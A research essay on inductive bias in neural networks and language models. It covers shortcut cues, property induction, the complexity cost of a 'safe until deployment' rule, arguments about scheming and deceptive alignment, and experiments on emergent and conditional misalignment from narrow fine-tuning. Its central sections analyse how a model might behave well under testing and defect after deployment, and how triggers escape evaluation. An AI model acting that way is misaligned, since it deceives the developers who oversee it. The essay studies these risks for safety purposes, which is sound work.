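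Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it works on ordinary examples but relies on a cue that can point to the wrong answer. Texture was a shortcut on ImageNet, and recent models still use others. *CueClash* (November 2026) tested how models judge the spatial relations between objects in three dimensions when the objects' positions in the flat image suggest either the right answer or the wrong one. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 96 percent of the time when the cue was helpful and 75 percent when it was misleading. GPT-5.5 fell from 96 to 61 percent, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 93 to 68 percent.

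When Claude Opus 5.5 received the objects' coordinates as text instead of the picture, along with definitions of the relations, it scored 99 and 96 percent. GPT-5.5 also did almost equally well in both conditions. So the models could apply the intended rule, but when given the picture they partly followed the easier one. These scores measure agreement with the correct answers, and people may make some of the same mistakes.

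An evaluation that contained only helpful cues would have scored all three models above 90 percent and missed the problem.

### Features that people cannot see

People can see both shape and texture, but networks also use features that people don't recognize. These features help explain adversarial examples. In one, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

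Researchers first assumed that such errors came from accidental details that networks had memorized from their training images. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues challenged this in 2019 with experiments discussed in Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. They altered images slightly so that a network would put each one in a different class, then labeled each image with that class, so a person might see a dog labeled "cat". Networks trained only on these images still classified new, unaltered photographs well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that real cats tend to have. When Ilyas and colleagues removed such patterns from training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Several skeptical research groups tried to refute the findings but largely replicated and extended them.

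Buckner points out that Quine's defense of people's innate sense of similarity doesn't rule out projectible predicates outside that sense. Many birds have an extra type of color receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people may have striking contrasts for them. The patterns that networks detect could likewise be real features of the world. Buckner speculates that such features help networks predict how proteins fold, which people find very hard to do by applying general principles.

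Alternatively, the patterns may be artifacts, by-products of how a system processes its input. Artifacts can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light was, although there was no flare in the scene. During a stay in Germany, Buckner had migraine auras (flickering, jagged shapes in the field of vision) only when cycling through one forest on sunny days. An aura was therefore a perfect sign that he was in that forest, although it wasn't part of the forest itself. Buckner recommends distinguishing artifacts from real features by checking whether different kinds of networks find the same pattern and whether changing the pattern changes anything else.

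Buckner's argument doesn't by itself show that people and networks order rules differently, because people can't prefer or reject a hypothesis about a pattern they can't see. Grue is different because people understand the predicate and still refuse to project it. To compare the orderings, researchers would have to make the hidden patterns visible, perhaps by coloring them in, and see whether people then relied on them. If people did, they would only have been missing a real regularity. People also have some sense of what the networks respond to. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone showed participants images that look like nonsense but that networks classify confidently, and for most of the images participants guessed the networks' labels well above chance.

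People and networks classify some altered images differently. In ordinary photographs, the visible animal and a hidden pattern occur together, so a rule based on either one fits the labels. When an alteration makes them conflict, people go by the animal and the network often goes by the pattern. Developers who want a cat detector want it to recognize the animal, so a network that goes by the pattern has not learned the intended generalization, even if the pattern is typical of cats.

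Proteins are different because nature determines the right answer, and a feature that helps predict that answer is useful even if no one understands the feature. I therefore think Buckner's argument is stronger for science than for rules of conduct, where the right answer depends on what people meant.

### Property induction in language models

Researchers can give language models the same written tasks that psychologists give to people. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), Han, Ransom and colleagues used property induction, in which people learn that some categories have a property and judge whether others have it too. They called the property "property P" to keep participants from relying on known facts. In the first experiment, 110 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the stronger argument in pairs about mammals, birds and vehicles. The 792 pairs covered 11 patterns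 that earlier research had found in human judgments.

The table shows five of the patterns. The last two columns give the number of domains, out of three, in which people or GPT-4 significantly favored the argument that the earlier research predicted they would favor.

| Pattern | Predicted stronger argument | Predicted weaker argument | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Robins and blue jays have P, so sparrows do | Robins and blue jays have P, so geese do | 3 | 3 |
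| Typicality | Robins have P, so all birds do | Penguins have P, so all birds do | 3 | 3 |
| Diversity | Hippos and hamsters have P, so all mammals do | Hippos and rhinos have P, so all mammals do | 0 | 2 |
| An extra example weakens a general claim | Crows and peacocks have P, so all birds do | Crows, peacocks and rabbits have P, so all birds do | 3 | 2 |
| An extra example weakens a specific claim | Flies have P, so bees do | Flies and orangutans have P, so bees do | 2 | 0 |

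GPT-3.5 did poorly and often seemed to choose by the order in which the arguments appeared. With the best of several prompts, GPT-4 matched people on most patterns. It failed most clearly on the last pattern, where it significantly favored the opposite argument in all three domains. People apparently assume that whoever chose the examples was trying to be helpful, so they take the mention of orangutans as a sign that P isn't specific to insects. GPT-4 tended to treat any further example as further support.

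In the second experiment, Han and colleagues recruited 610 people to rate single arguments. When the conclusion was about a particular kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4's ratings matched people's nearly as well as those of a model that psychologists had designed for such arguments. But when the conclusion was about all mammals and the evidence was about just one species, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's.

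Because P has no content, these experiments compare how far people and models extend a property from one category to another, but not which properties they extend. A model could match every human answer about P and still project "grue" where people project "green".

### Rules that models state and rules they follow

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, gave GPT-4 a few examples of inputs and outputs and asked it to write a general rule. In one task, "select the smallest item" might fit the first two examples, but only "select the first item" fits all three. If a rule didn't fit some of the examples, GPT-4 could revise it.

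GPT-4's rules worked well when a separate computer program applied them. On a task that required translating commands in a small made-up language, the rules completely solved more than 80 percent of the problems this way, but almost none when GPT-4 applied them itself. The rules also differed in content and form from those people wrote, and were often wordier.

Current models are far more capable, so the size of this gap is probably out of date. The result is still a reason not to treat a model's explanation as a measurement of its inductive bias, because a model can output the rule a person would have chosen and then behave according to a different one.

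### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

*The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the language-model experiment closest in form to Goodman's riddle. In one task, a model learns that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and then has to name a yellow cube. The examples fit two rules equally well. The words could refer to shape, which would make the yellow cube a dax, or to color, which would make it a fep.

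Allen and colleagues tested versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude with photographs of toy blocks and with written descriptions. On average, the models moderately favored shape, as people do from an early age. The preference was usually stronger with photographs. With text, the preference depended on the wording. Models were more likely to generalize by shape after reading about "an object that has shape cube and color red" than about "an object that has color red and shape cube".

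The two descriptions state the same facts, so changing only how the examples were described changed what the models projected from them. This may not be a fault, since speakers sometimes put the most informative word first and a model may have picked up that habit from human writing. The effects varied in size and even direction among models and tasks. The evidence about people comes from earlier studies with other objects, so it supports the claim that people and models both tend to favor shape, but not that they favor it equally strongly.

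However, color and shape are both ordinary properties. No published experiment appears to have given people and language models the same examples of a grue-like predicate, or of any predicate that changes at a certain time, and compared their predictions about what comes next.

Asking a model about emeralds would be a poor substitute. A model trained on discussions of Goodman's riddle can answer that people project "green", regardless of what its own training would lead it to project. Even a well-designed test in a prompt would not be enough, because earlier work that Allen and colleagues cite found that models generalize differently from examples in a prompt than from examples in their training data. Safety training adjusts the weights, so generalization from training data matters more for the safe-until-deployment rule.

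### Agreement inside and outside the tested range

Even for ordinary pictures, a network that resembles people in one range of cases may not resemble them in another. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted images by how much each distortion reduced human accuracy and compared the errors of people and networks at each level. Vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people. Of the two main types of image classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers, one made more human-like errors under mild distortions and the other did under strong distortions. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

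Even if a person and a network agree on many test items, their agreement is strong evidence only about further items from the same source, as with Valiant's guarantee.

Conflict tests avoid this limitation when researchers can produce an input that distinguishes the candidate rules, as they did by making an image of a cat with an elephant's skin. When they can't, they have to use what they know about the network to estimate how likely it was to learn each rule. They can start by estimating how much complexity an exception for deployment adds to a rule.

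## What a network pays in complexity for the rule "safe until deployment"

The most direct way to write the safe-until-deployment rule is to start from the always-safe rule and add to it. The additions are another way of behaving, a detector for the deployment cue, and a branch that switches between the two behaviors:

L(safe until deployment) = L(safe behavior) + L(alternative behavior) + L(cue detector) + L(branch).

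The always-safe rule needs only the first term, so the difference Δ between the two lengths is the sum of the other three. If a rule's prior probability halves with each extra bit, the prior odds of the conditional rule against the always-safe rule are 2^−Δ.

Suppose the alternative behavior and the detector take five bits each and the branch takes two. Then Δ is 12, and the odds are 1 to 4,096. Real programs need far more bits than this.

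Tests without the cue leave these odds at 1 to 4,096, because both rules predict safe behavior on all of them. A single safe response to a test with the cue excludes any rule that always produces unsafe behavior when the cue is present. If a rule produces unsafe behavior on only 1 percent of inputs with the cue, each safe response with the cue present multiplies the rule's odds by 0.99, so it takes about 69 such responses to halve them.

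A cue can take little computation to detect even if nobody can put it in a test. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* gives the example of a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A model could check the factors with one multiplication, but developers have no publicly known way to produce them.

### Three description languages

The 12-bit figure is for a model that has to build every part of the exception from scratch. A pretrained language model usually doesn't, because its training text describes both harmful conduct and the testing of AI systems. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) reports asking GPT-4 what "deceptive alignment" means and getting a detailed explanation of how a model might pretend to be aligned until it had enough power. Suppose a model already represents the cue and the alternative behavior, so that the rule needs one bit to refer to each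 and one more for the branch. Then Δ is 3, and the odds are 1 to 8.

A language could also have a basic term for "safe until deployment". The always-safe rule would then be that term plus a clause that cancels the switch. If the clause takes 12 bits, the odds favor the conditional rule by 4,096 to 1.

| What the language already contains | Extra bits for the conditional rule | Odds of conditional to plain |
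|---|---|---|
| Safe behavior only | 12 | 1 to 4,096 |
| Safe behavior, the alternative and the cue | 3 | 1 to 8 |
| "Safe until deployment" as a basic term | −12 | 4,096 to 1 |

The last row is less contrived than it may look, because familiar words such as "two-faced" come close to it. A network trained on human text might represent that idea as a unit. Marty and colleagues note that the length of a rule depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm's basic operations can contain any amount of prior knowledge about a task.

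So far the comparison has involved only one exception, but there are many possible cues. If a language had 4,096 exceptions that each added 12 bits to the description, together they would be as probable as the plain rule. Their total probability is limited, though. Suppose that after the description of safe behavior, a 0 means "no exception" and a 1 means "an exception follows". All the exceptions share the probability of the 1, so together they are at most as probable as the plain rule. If the code instead gave "no exception" 7/8 of the probability, the odds of all exceptions together would be at most 1 to 7.

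The exception's complexity also matters when training data contain a weak version of the cue. Under the trade-off that Marty and colleagues describe, if recognizing a test-like context saves 0.01 bits per example, it takes 1,200 examples to offset a 12-bit exception and 300 to offset a 3-bit one.

Researchers have deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appears, but *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out that these experiments can't show whether such behavior would arise by accident.

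### One goal instead of two behaviors

A driver who wants to get home quickly without being fined slows down for speed cameras and speeds up after them. This one aim, together with knowledge of where the cameras are, produces both kinds of driving, so the driver doesn't need a rule with an exception for roads without cameras.

A model could come to behave safely until deployment in the same way. Suppose it plans toward some long-term goal and has learned that developers retrain models that misbehave in tests. Behaving well then serves the goal during testing, whatever the goal is, but may not after deployment. Researchers call this scheming or deceptive alignment. The model's rule changes at deployment, as grue does at *t*, if we describe it in terms of behavior, but it stays the same if we describe it in terms of goals.

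Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) argues that training favors such models by default. Hubinger assumes training tasks so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want, and treats the model as having three parts:

L(model) = L(world model) + L(planning procedure) + L(goal).

Every successful model needs roughly the same world model and planning procedure, so the difference in complexity lies in their goals. One kind of model has the developers' aims written into its goal in full. Another has the goal of doing whatever the developers want, which requires specifying how to find that out. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, so training can favor the shortest one. The more complicated the developers' aims are, the longer an honest model's goal has to be, while the shortest goal for a schemer stays the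 same length.

In the earlier notation, this makes Δ negative. If the schemer's goal is 10 bits shorter, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favor. Hubinger describes developers as some number of "bits underwater" and thinks it is unclear how many. Ten bits might be easy to make up, but 10,000 might require developers to change how they train models.

A schemer needs both its own goal and an understanding of what the developers want, but Hubinger argues that every successful model has this understanding in its world model. The schemer only has to work out, each time it runs, that acting on this understanding is useful, which takes extra computation but no extra description. A bias toward fast computation would therefore count against schemers, but Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on such a bias and still build competitive models. In an experiment with translation models, the smallest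 networks that fit their training data almost perfectly had the worst results on new data.

### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals but thinks the difference is very small. He mostly measures simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses, rather than by program length, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

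Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1 percent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer can't save these parameters, because it needs the concept of honesty to pass tests of honesty. It can save only on the connection between a concept and the planning procedure, which we can picture as an address in a dictionary. If the dictionary has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

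Carlsmith compares this with the computation a schemer needs for its extra reasoning. If a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence and needs ten of them to conclude that it should do well in training, it uses about 0.1 percent of its computation to reach that conclusion. This seems a much greater burden than 50 parameters. Carlsmith calls the calculation very rough, since a model that reasoned in parallel or remembered its conclusion would lose less computation.

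Whether 50 bits is a small number depends on how training rewards simplicity. It is negligible as a share of a trillion parameters. But if a rule's probability halves with each extra bit, a 50-bit advantage means odds of about a quadrillion to one. Carlsmith's conclusion is reasonable if simple rules do well mainly because they leave more parameters for other work, which is the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing. It doesn't follow if the probability that training selects a rule roughly halves with each extra bit. Mingard and colleagues found something like this halving, but only as a broad trend in small networks.

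The result also depends on how the dictionary assigns addresses. If every concept has a 50-bit address, no goal is simpler than any other, and schemers have an advantage only because so many goals would lead to scheming. If frequently used concepts have shorter addresses and the address for "honesty" is five bits long, honesty alone has 1/32 of the total probability, and all other goals share at most 31/32.

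Carlsmith points out that the developers' chosen goal is especially prominent in training, so it may well be one of the easier goals to refer to. Otherwise, a strong preference for simple goals would have odd implications. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up pursuing hydrogen. There is also less reason to expect a preference for simplicity to help with goals than with beliefs, because there is usually no true goal for a simple one to match.

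### What the counting arguments count

Hubinger also argues by counting, using an analogy by Buck Shlegeris. Jesus, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal could all follow the Bible perfectly, but for different reasons. Jesus has the same values as God, Luther wants to do what the Bible tells him, and Pascal fears punishment. There is essentially one possible Jesus and there are several possible Luthers, but there are far more possible Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

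*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, a draw from that space will probably be an X.

Carlsmith doubts the strict version because it treats each possible model as equally likely. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't say much about where Bob eats without knowing which cuisine he likes. Training may also overcome a large ratio easily. If schemers' goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 and each training step could halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps would be enough to find another kind of goal, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" version, which holds that there seem to be many ways to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless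 something rules it out. Taking other considerations into account, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a model that was trained with standard methods, pursued goals, understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than people.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalize. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every new problem wrong, but the trained network got new problems right. An inability to represent the bad functions doesn't explain this, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks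 that fit their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how someone divides the possibilities, as the example of the two emeralds showed.

This is a strong objection to counting functions, but one can count weight settings instead. Commenters on the essay replied that more weight settings produce a simple function than a complex one, as with "green" in the two-input network, so counting settings would correctly predict that networks generalize. On this reading, the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same, because a short description leaves more bits free to take any value. Counting settings avoids the parody, but it requires an estimate of how many settings produce schemers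 and how many produce honest models, and nobody has one for a large language model.

Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals in particular. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested that indifference might be acceptable for fundamental variables, those that explain the others. Goals would qualify if every model had a separate slot for its goal and the contents of that slot explained the model's behavior. Belrose and Pope think networks instead learn many habits that apply in particular contexts, and that people use the word "goal" to summarize the resulting behavior. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts, so it would be inefficient for training to produce a general-purpose slot.

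Even an explicit internal objective might not produce scheming. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough proposals, the system might choose a plan in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would have no tendency to choose blackmail, because the classifier learned to score ordinary medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

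The two sides assume different description languages. Hubinger's has "world model", "planning procedure" and "goal" as basic terms, so the switch at deployment needs no separate description. Belrose and Pope's has behaviors in contexts as its basic terms, so the network needs the cue detector and the branch, and the exception adds complexity again. Which language is closer to a network's own is an empirical question about its internal structure. Belrose and Pope's picture is plausible for a classifier but less obviously right for current language models, which can take a goal from a written instruction and work toward it for hours. That requires some general way of turning goals into actions, but not a lasting goal of the model's own.

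Belrose and Pope give another reason to expect the rule "safe until deployment" to be complex for a network. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle sign of deployment. But how subtle a sign is depends on how the network represents it. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer, and language models learn to respond to it.

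Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their criticisms undermine the strict counting argument but don't support such a low figure. Their evidence that networks generalize as people want comes from cases where someone could check the answer, and a schemer would also do well in those cases.

### When a simpler unintended rule wins

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. "Get the coin" and "go right" had fit every training level equally well. A person watching the game would probably guess that the coin was the goal, but a fixed direction was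 apparently easier for the network to learn than an object it had to find. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels solved the problem.

In this example the unintended rule has no exception clause and is the shorter rule, so a stronger preference for simplicity would make the network more likely to learn it. In the first comparison in this section, by contrast, simplicity favored the intended rule.

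A simpler rule can also win for a time when it does measurably worse. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, work out when this happens in an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. They measure a policy's performance by its regret *G*, the amount by which its average reward falls short of the best possible. They measure its complexity by the local learning coefficient λ, which is low if many nearby settings of the weights perform almost equally well. After *n* training episodes, learning favors the policy with the lowest value of

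*n*G + λ log *n*,

leaving out smaller terms. Let δG be the extra regret of the simpler policy and δλ the extra complexity of the better one. The simpler policy wins as long as

δλ > (*n* / log *n*) δG.

Since *n* / log *n* keeps growing, the better policy eventually takes over if δG is greater than zero.

Elliott and colleagues looked for these stages in a game where a mouse searches an 11-by-11 grid for cheese. In one set of 25 runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The network first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, picking up the cheese on the way if it could, and later to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. The average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 to 329 over these stages, and regret fell sharply at each transition. If training had stopped at the second stage, the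 network would still have headed for the corner. When the cheese was always in the corner, nothing in training favored moving on from that rule.

The last two stages differ in complexity by 203. If the simpler policy's regret were 0.1 higher, the formula would put the switch at about 20,000 episodes, and if it were 0.01 higher, at about 250,000. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has yet worked out how closely ordinary training follows the idealized process. The experiment does support the qualitative prediction that policies get better and more complex in sudden steps.

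Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off could favor policies that gather resources or control. A model trained in many environments might do best by recognizing each one and tailoring its response. But "acquire resources first" could be simpler than a long list of tailored responses and work almost as well, so training might produce that policy instead.

If the cue never appears in training, δG is zero for "safe" and "safe until deployment", and the formula favors whichever rule has the lower λ, however long training lasts. The plain rule need not have the lower λ, because λ counts only what affects performance during training. Weights that do nothing until the cue appears can take any value without changing the regret, so an exception made of such weights adds nothing to λ. The weights a schemer uses to reason from a long-term goal to good behavior do count toward λ, because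 that reasoning has to work in every training episode. If the plain rule and the rule with the exception have equal λ, the choice between them depends on the smaller terms that the formula leaves out, including the prior over weights. For a language model in safety training, that prior depends largely on pretraining.

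## How fine-tuned language models choose between general and conditional rules

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a finished language model, is a fairly direct way to see which rules pretraining has made easy to learn. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

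Let *d* = 1 when a request is about code, and *m* = 1 when the model misbehaves. Every training example has *d* = 1 and *m* = 1, and so fits both "always misbehave" (*m* = 1) and "misbehave only on code" (*m* = *d*). This pair has the same form as "safe" and "safe until deployment", with misbehavior in place of safe behavior, but here researchers can easily test the model on inputs with *d* = 0.

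GPT-4o's behavior fell between the two rules. It gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a standard set of open questions, and to 65 percent when the prompts contained reminders of coding.

Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the broad effect. This is some of the clearest evidence that people and language models rank rules differently. Still, the broad rule is not much like grue, because people who hear the result can easily understand why someone who hides flaws in code might be malicious in general. So the experts may have understood both rules well and misjudged which one was easier for the model.

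### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

In 2026 Anna Soligo and colleagues made a model learn the narrow rule so that they could compare it with the broad one. They fine-tuned on bad medical advice and added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The penalty used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log (*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)),

where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models give to each possible output *y*. It is zero when the two models agree. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice and behaved well elsewhere. So the model is able to represent the narrow rule, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't lead to it.

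Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it fits the training data well with a weight change of small norm, and stable if it still fits well after random noise is added to that change. The broad solution did better on both. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the model returned to the broad solution. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite this return as a reason to consider the penalty a fragile defense. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports something similar for a penalty on internal features linked to misalignment. After two passes through a set of bad financial advice, about 32 percent of answers were misaligned even with the penalty still in force.

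Both measures resemble notions of simplicity from work on smaller networks, namely the norm that weight decay penalizes and the local learning coefficient.

The penalty's effect depends on which inputs it covers. Kaczér and colleagues applied one to the harmful training examples themselves, and it suppressed both the general and the narrow rule. In a small Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 19.8 to 1.6 percent on general questions and from 51.7 to 35.8 percent on medical questions. To get the narrow rule, developers have to specify during training where the behavior should stop.

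One proposed explanation for the broad rule's advantage is that the narrow rule needs a gate, an internal check for whether a question is medical, and the gate's errors increase the loss. Suppose the gate misses 2 percent of medical questions. On those, the model gives good advice where the training data contain bad advice, and each miss might add 20 bits of loss. That averages 0.4 bits per example, or 2,400 bits over 6,000 examples. The broad rule has no gate, so it avoids this loss. A gate is also one more part that random noise can disrupt, which would explain the difference in stability. The explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require measuring how often the gate fails.

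Another explanation is that the model already has something close to the broad rule. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity into many separate features. Of the 2.1 million features, the one they called the "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

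On this account, pretraining teaches the model many characters. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes one of them more active because that character would give bad advice, and the model picks up the character's other habits too. In the terms of the previous section, "malicious character" is a basic term in the model's description language. The broad rule only has to point to that term, while the narrow rule must also add a condition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the claim that the character exists before fine-tuning, since it extracts the relevant internal directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

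Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers. A reward is only a number and carries much less information than a worked example, so they infer that general misalignment must be "easy to specify" for the model.

### How far the preference holds

Fine-tuned models don't always learn the broad rule. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which most of these experiments use, trains a small set of added weights, while full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's original weights. Under full fine-tuning, training on insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment, but training on bad medical advice produced it in about 22 percent of answers. Penalizing the size of the weight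 change did not make the model learn the broad rule from insecure code. At least for that dataset, this counts against the idea that models learn the broad rule simply because it needs a smaller weight change.

The preference also varies during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to checkpoints of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some checkpoints became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly. The ordering from simple to complex that fine-tuning follows seems to depend on which concepts the model has at that point, since a fixed ordering shouldn't produce these reversals.

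For finished models, though, the amount of spread can be quite regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one domain and measured unsafe answers in others. They converted each rate into a *z*-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. For each pair of domains, the results lay close to a straight line,

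*z*(other domain) ≈ α + β *z*(training domain),

and roughly the same line fitted all five models. There were exceptions, such as one model whose slope was 0.16 for a pair of domains where the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the line relating its bad medical advice to its bad advice on home repairs. So weight decay reduced bad advice on home repairs mainly by making the model worse at learning the bad medical advice, rather than by making it learn a narrower rule. Training only the last three layers did produce a narrower rule. The slope of the line was then 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained.

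Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models to flatter users when answering legal questions. The models then flattered users about equally often on finance, security and sports, so the subject seems not to have affected their flattery.

### Old names for birds

The broad rule can be harmless. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model fine-tuned to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were in the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

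The examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would". A person given the same list would probably infer the first rule. The second rule covers far more, but it could well be shorter for a model trained on a lot of nineteenth-century text that can represent the period as a unit. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) treats this result and emergent misalignment as instances of one phenomenon, in which training on one behavior brings out others that depend on it.

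This example also shows why we need to be careful when counting a rule's conditions. "Answer as if it were the nineteenth century" is unconditional in the sense that it applies to every subject. But the example shows that a model can represent a date as something that changes all of its behavior at once, which a date-based deployment cue would require.

Nobody has found a reliable way to predict such effects from a description of the training data. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models toward each of 24 traits, such as power-seeking and cooperation, and measured how the other traits changed. They scored predictions by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions reached about 0.35 at best, and predictions based on how the traits go together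 in people reached 0.32. Predictions based on running the same fine-tuning on other models reached 0.71.

Language models generalize much more like one another than like people. In one case, training models to be more cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, although human psychology would lead us to expect the opposite. The human correlations are rough because Claude estimated them from its knowledge of the psychological literature, but the gap between models and people is large.

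### What happens when the data include good behavior

Real training data contain many examples of good behavior outside the narrow domain, but the experiments so far gave the model none. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1.

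Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the insecure examples. With only 20 percent insecure code in the mix, 22.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2 percent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. At 90 percent insecure code, the rates were 25.0 and 43.3 percent. The good examples had confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the harmful data rather than removing it, which the researchers call conditional misalignment.

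The condition the model learns is broader than the training data require. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but it did 8.7 percent of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. The model had learned something closer to "behave badly when the sea is mentioned" than to "poison the fish dishes", which is how someone who read the recipes might describe the rule.

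*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains this as a shortcut. It divides a prompt into the situation the user describes and the request the user makes. A model fine-tuned on bad legal advice should give bad advice only when the user requests legal advice. But if the good examples never mention a legal situation, the model can predict bad behavior from the situation alone, which is easier to detect than the request.

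They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by copying sentences about users' situations from the harmful data and attaching them to ordinary requests with good answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when a sentence about the harmful domain came before a general question. Each mixture added 1,080 examples to the original 5,400.

| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
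|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary requests | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half with sentences from everyday chats | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half with sentences from the harmful data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

With the last mixture, the model still gave bad advice on over 90 percent of requests within the harmful domain. The added sentences therefore moved the conditional rule's boundary closer to where a person would have drawn it, without weakening the rule. Even sentences about unrelated everyday situations produced much of this shift, which suggests that part of the learned cue was just the presence of a personal story before the question.

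Measured rates of misalignment also depend on the test. Researchers have disagreed about whether mixing in good data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes much of the disagreement to the standard questions being short. Lengthening the prompts substantially changed the measured rates in two sizes of Qwen model. Comparing two methods on the short questions alone may therefore be misleading, and a low score is weak evidence that a model has no conditional rule.

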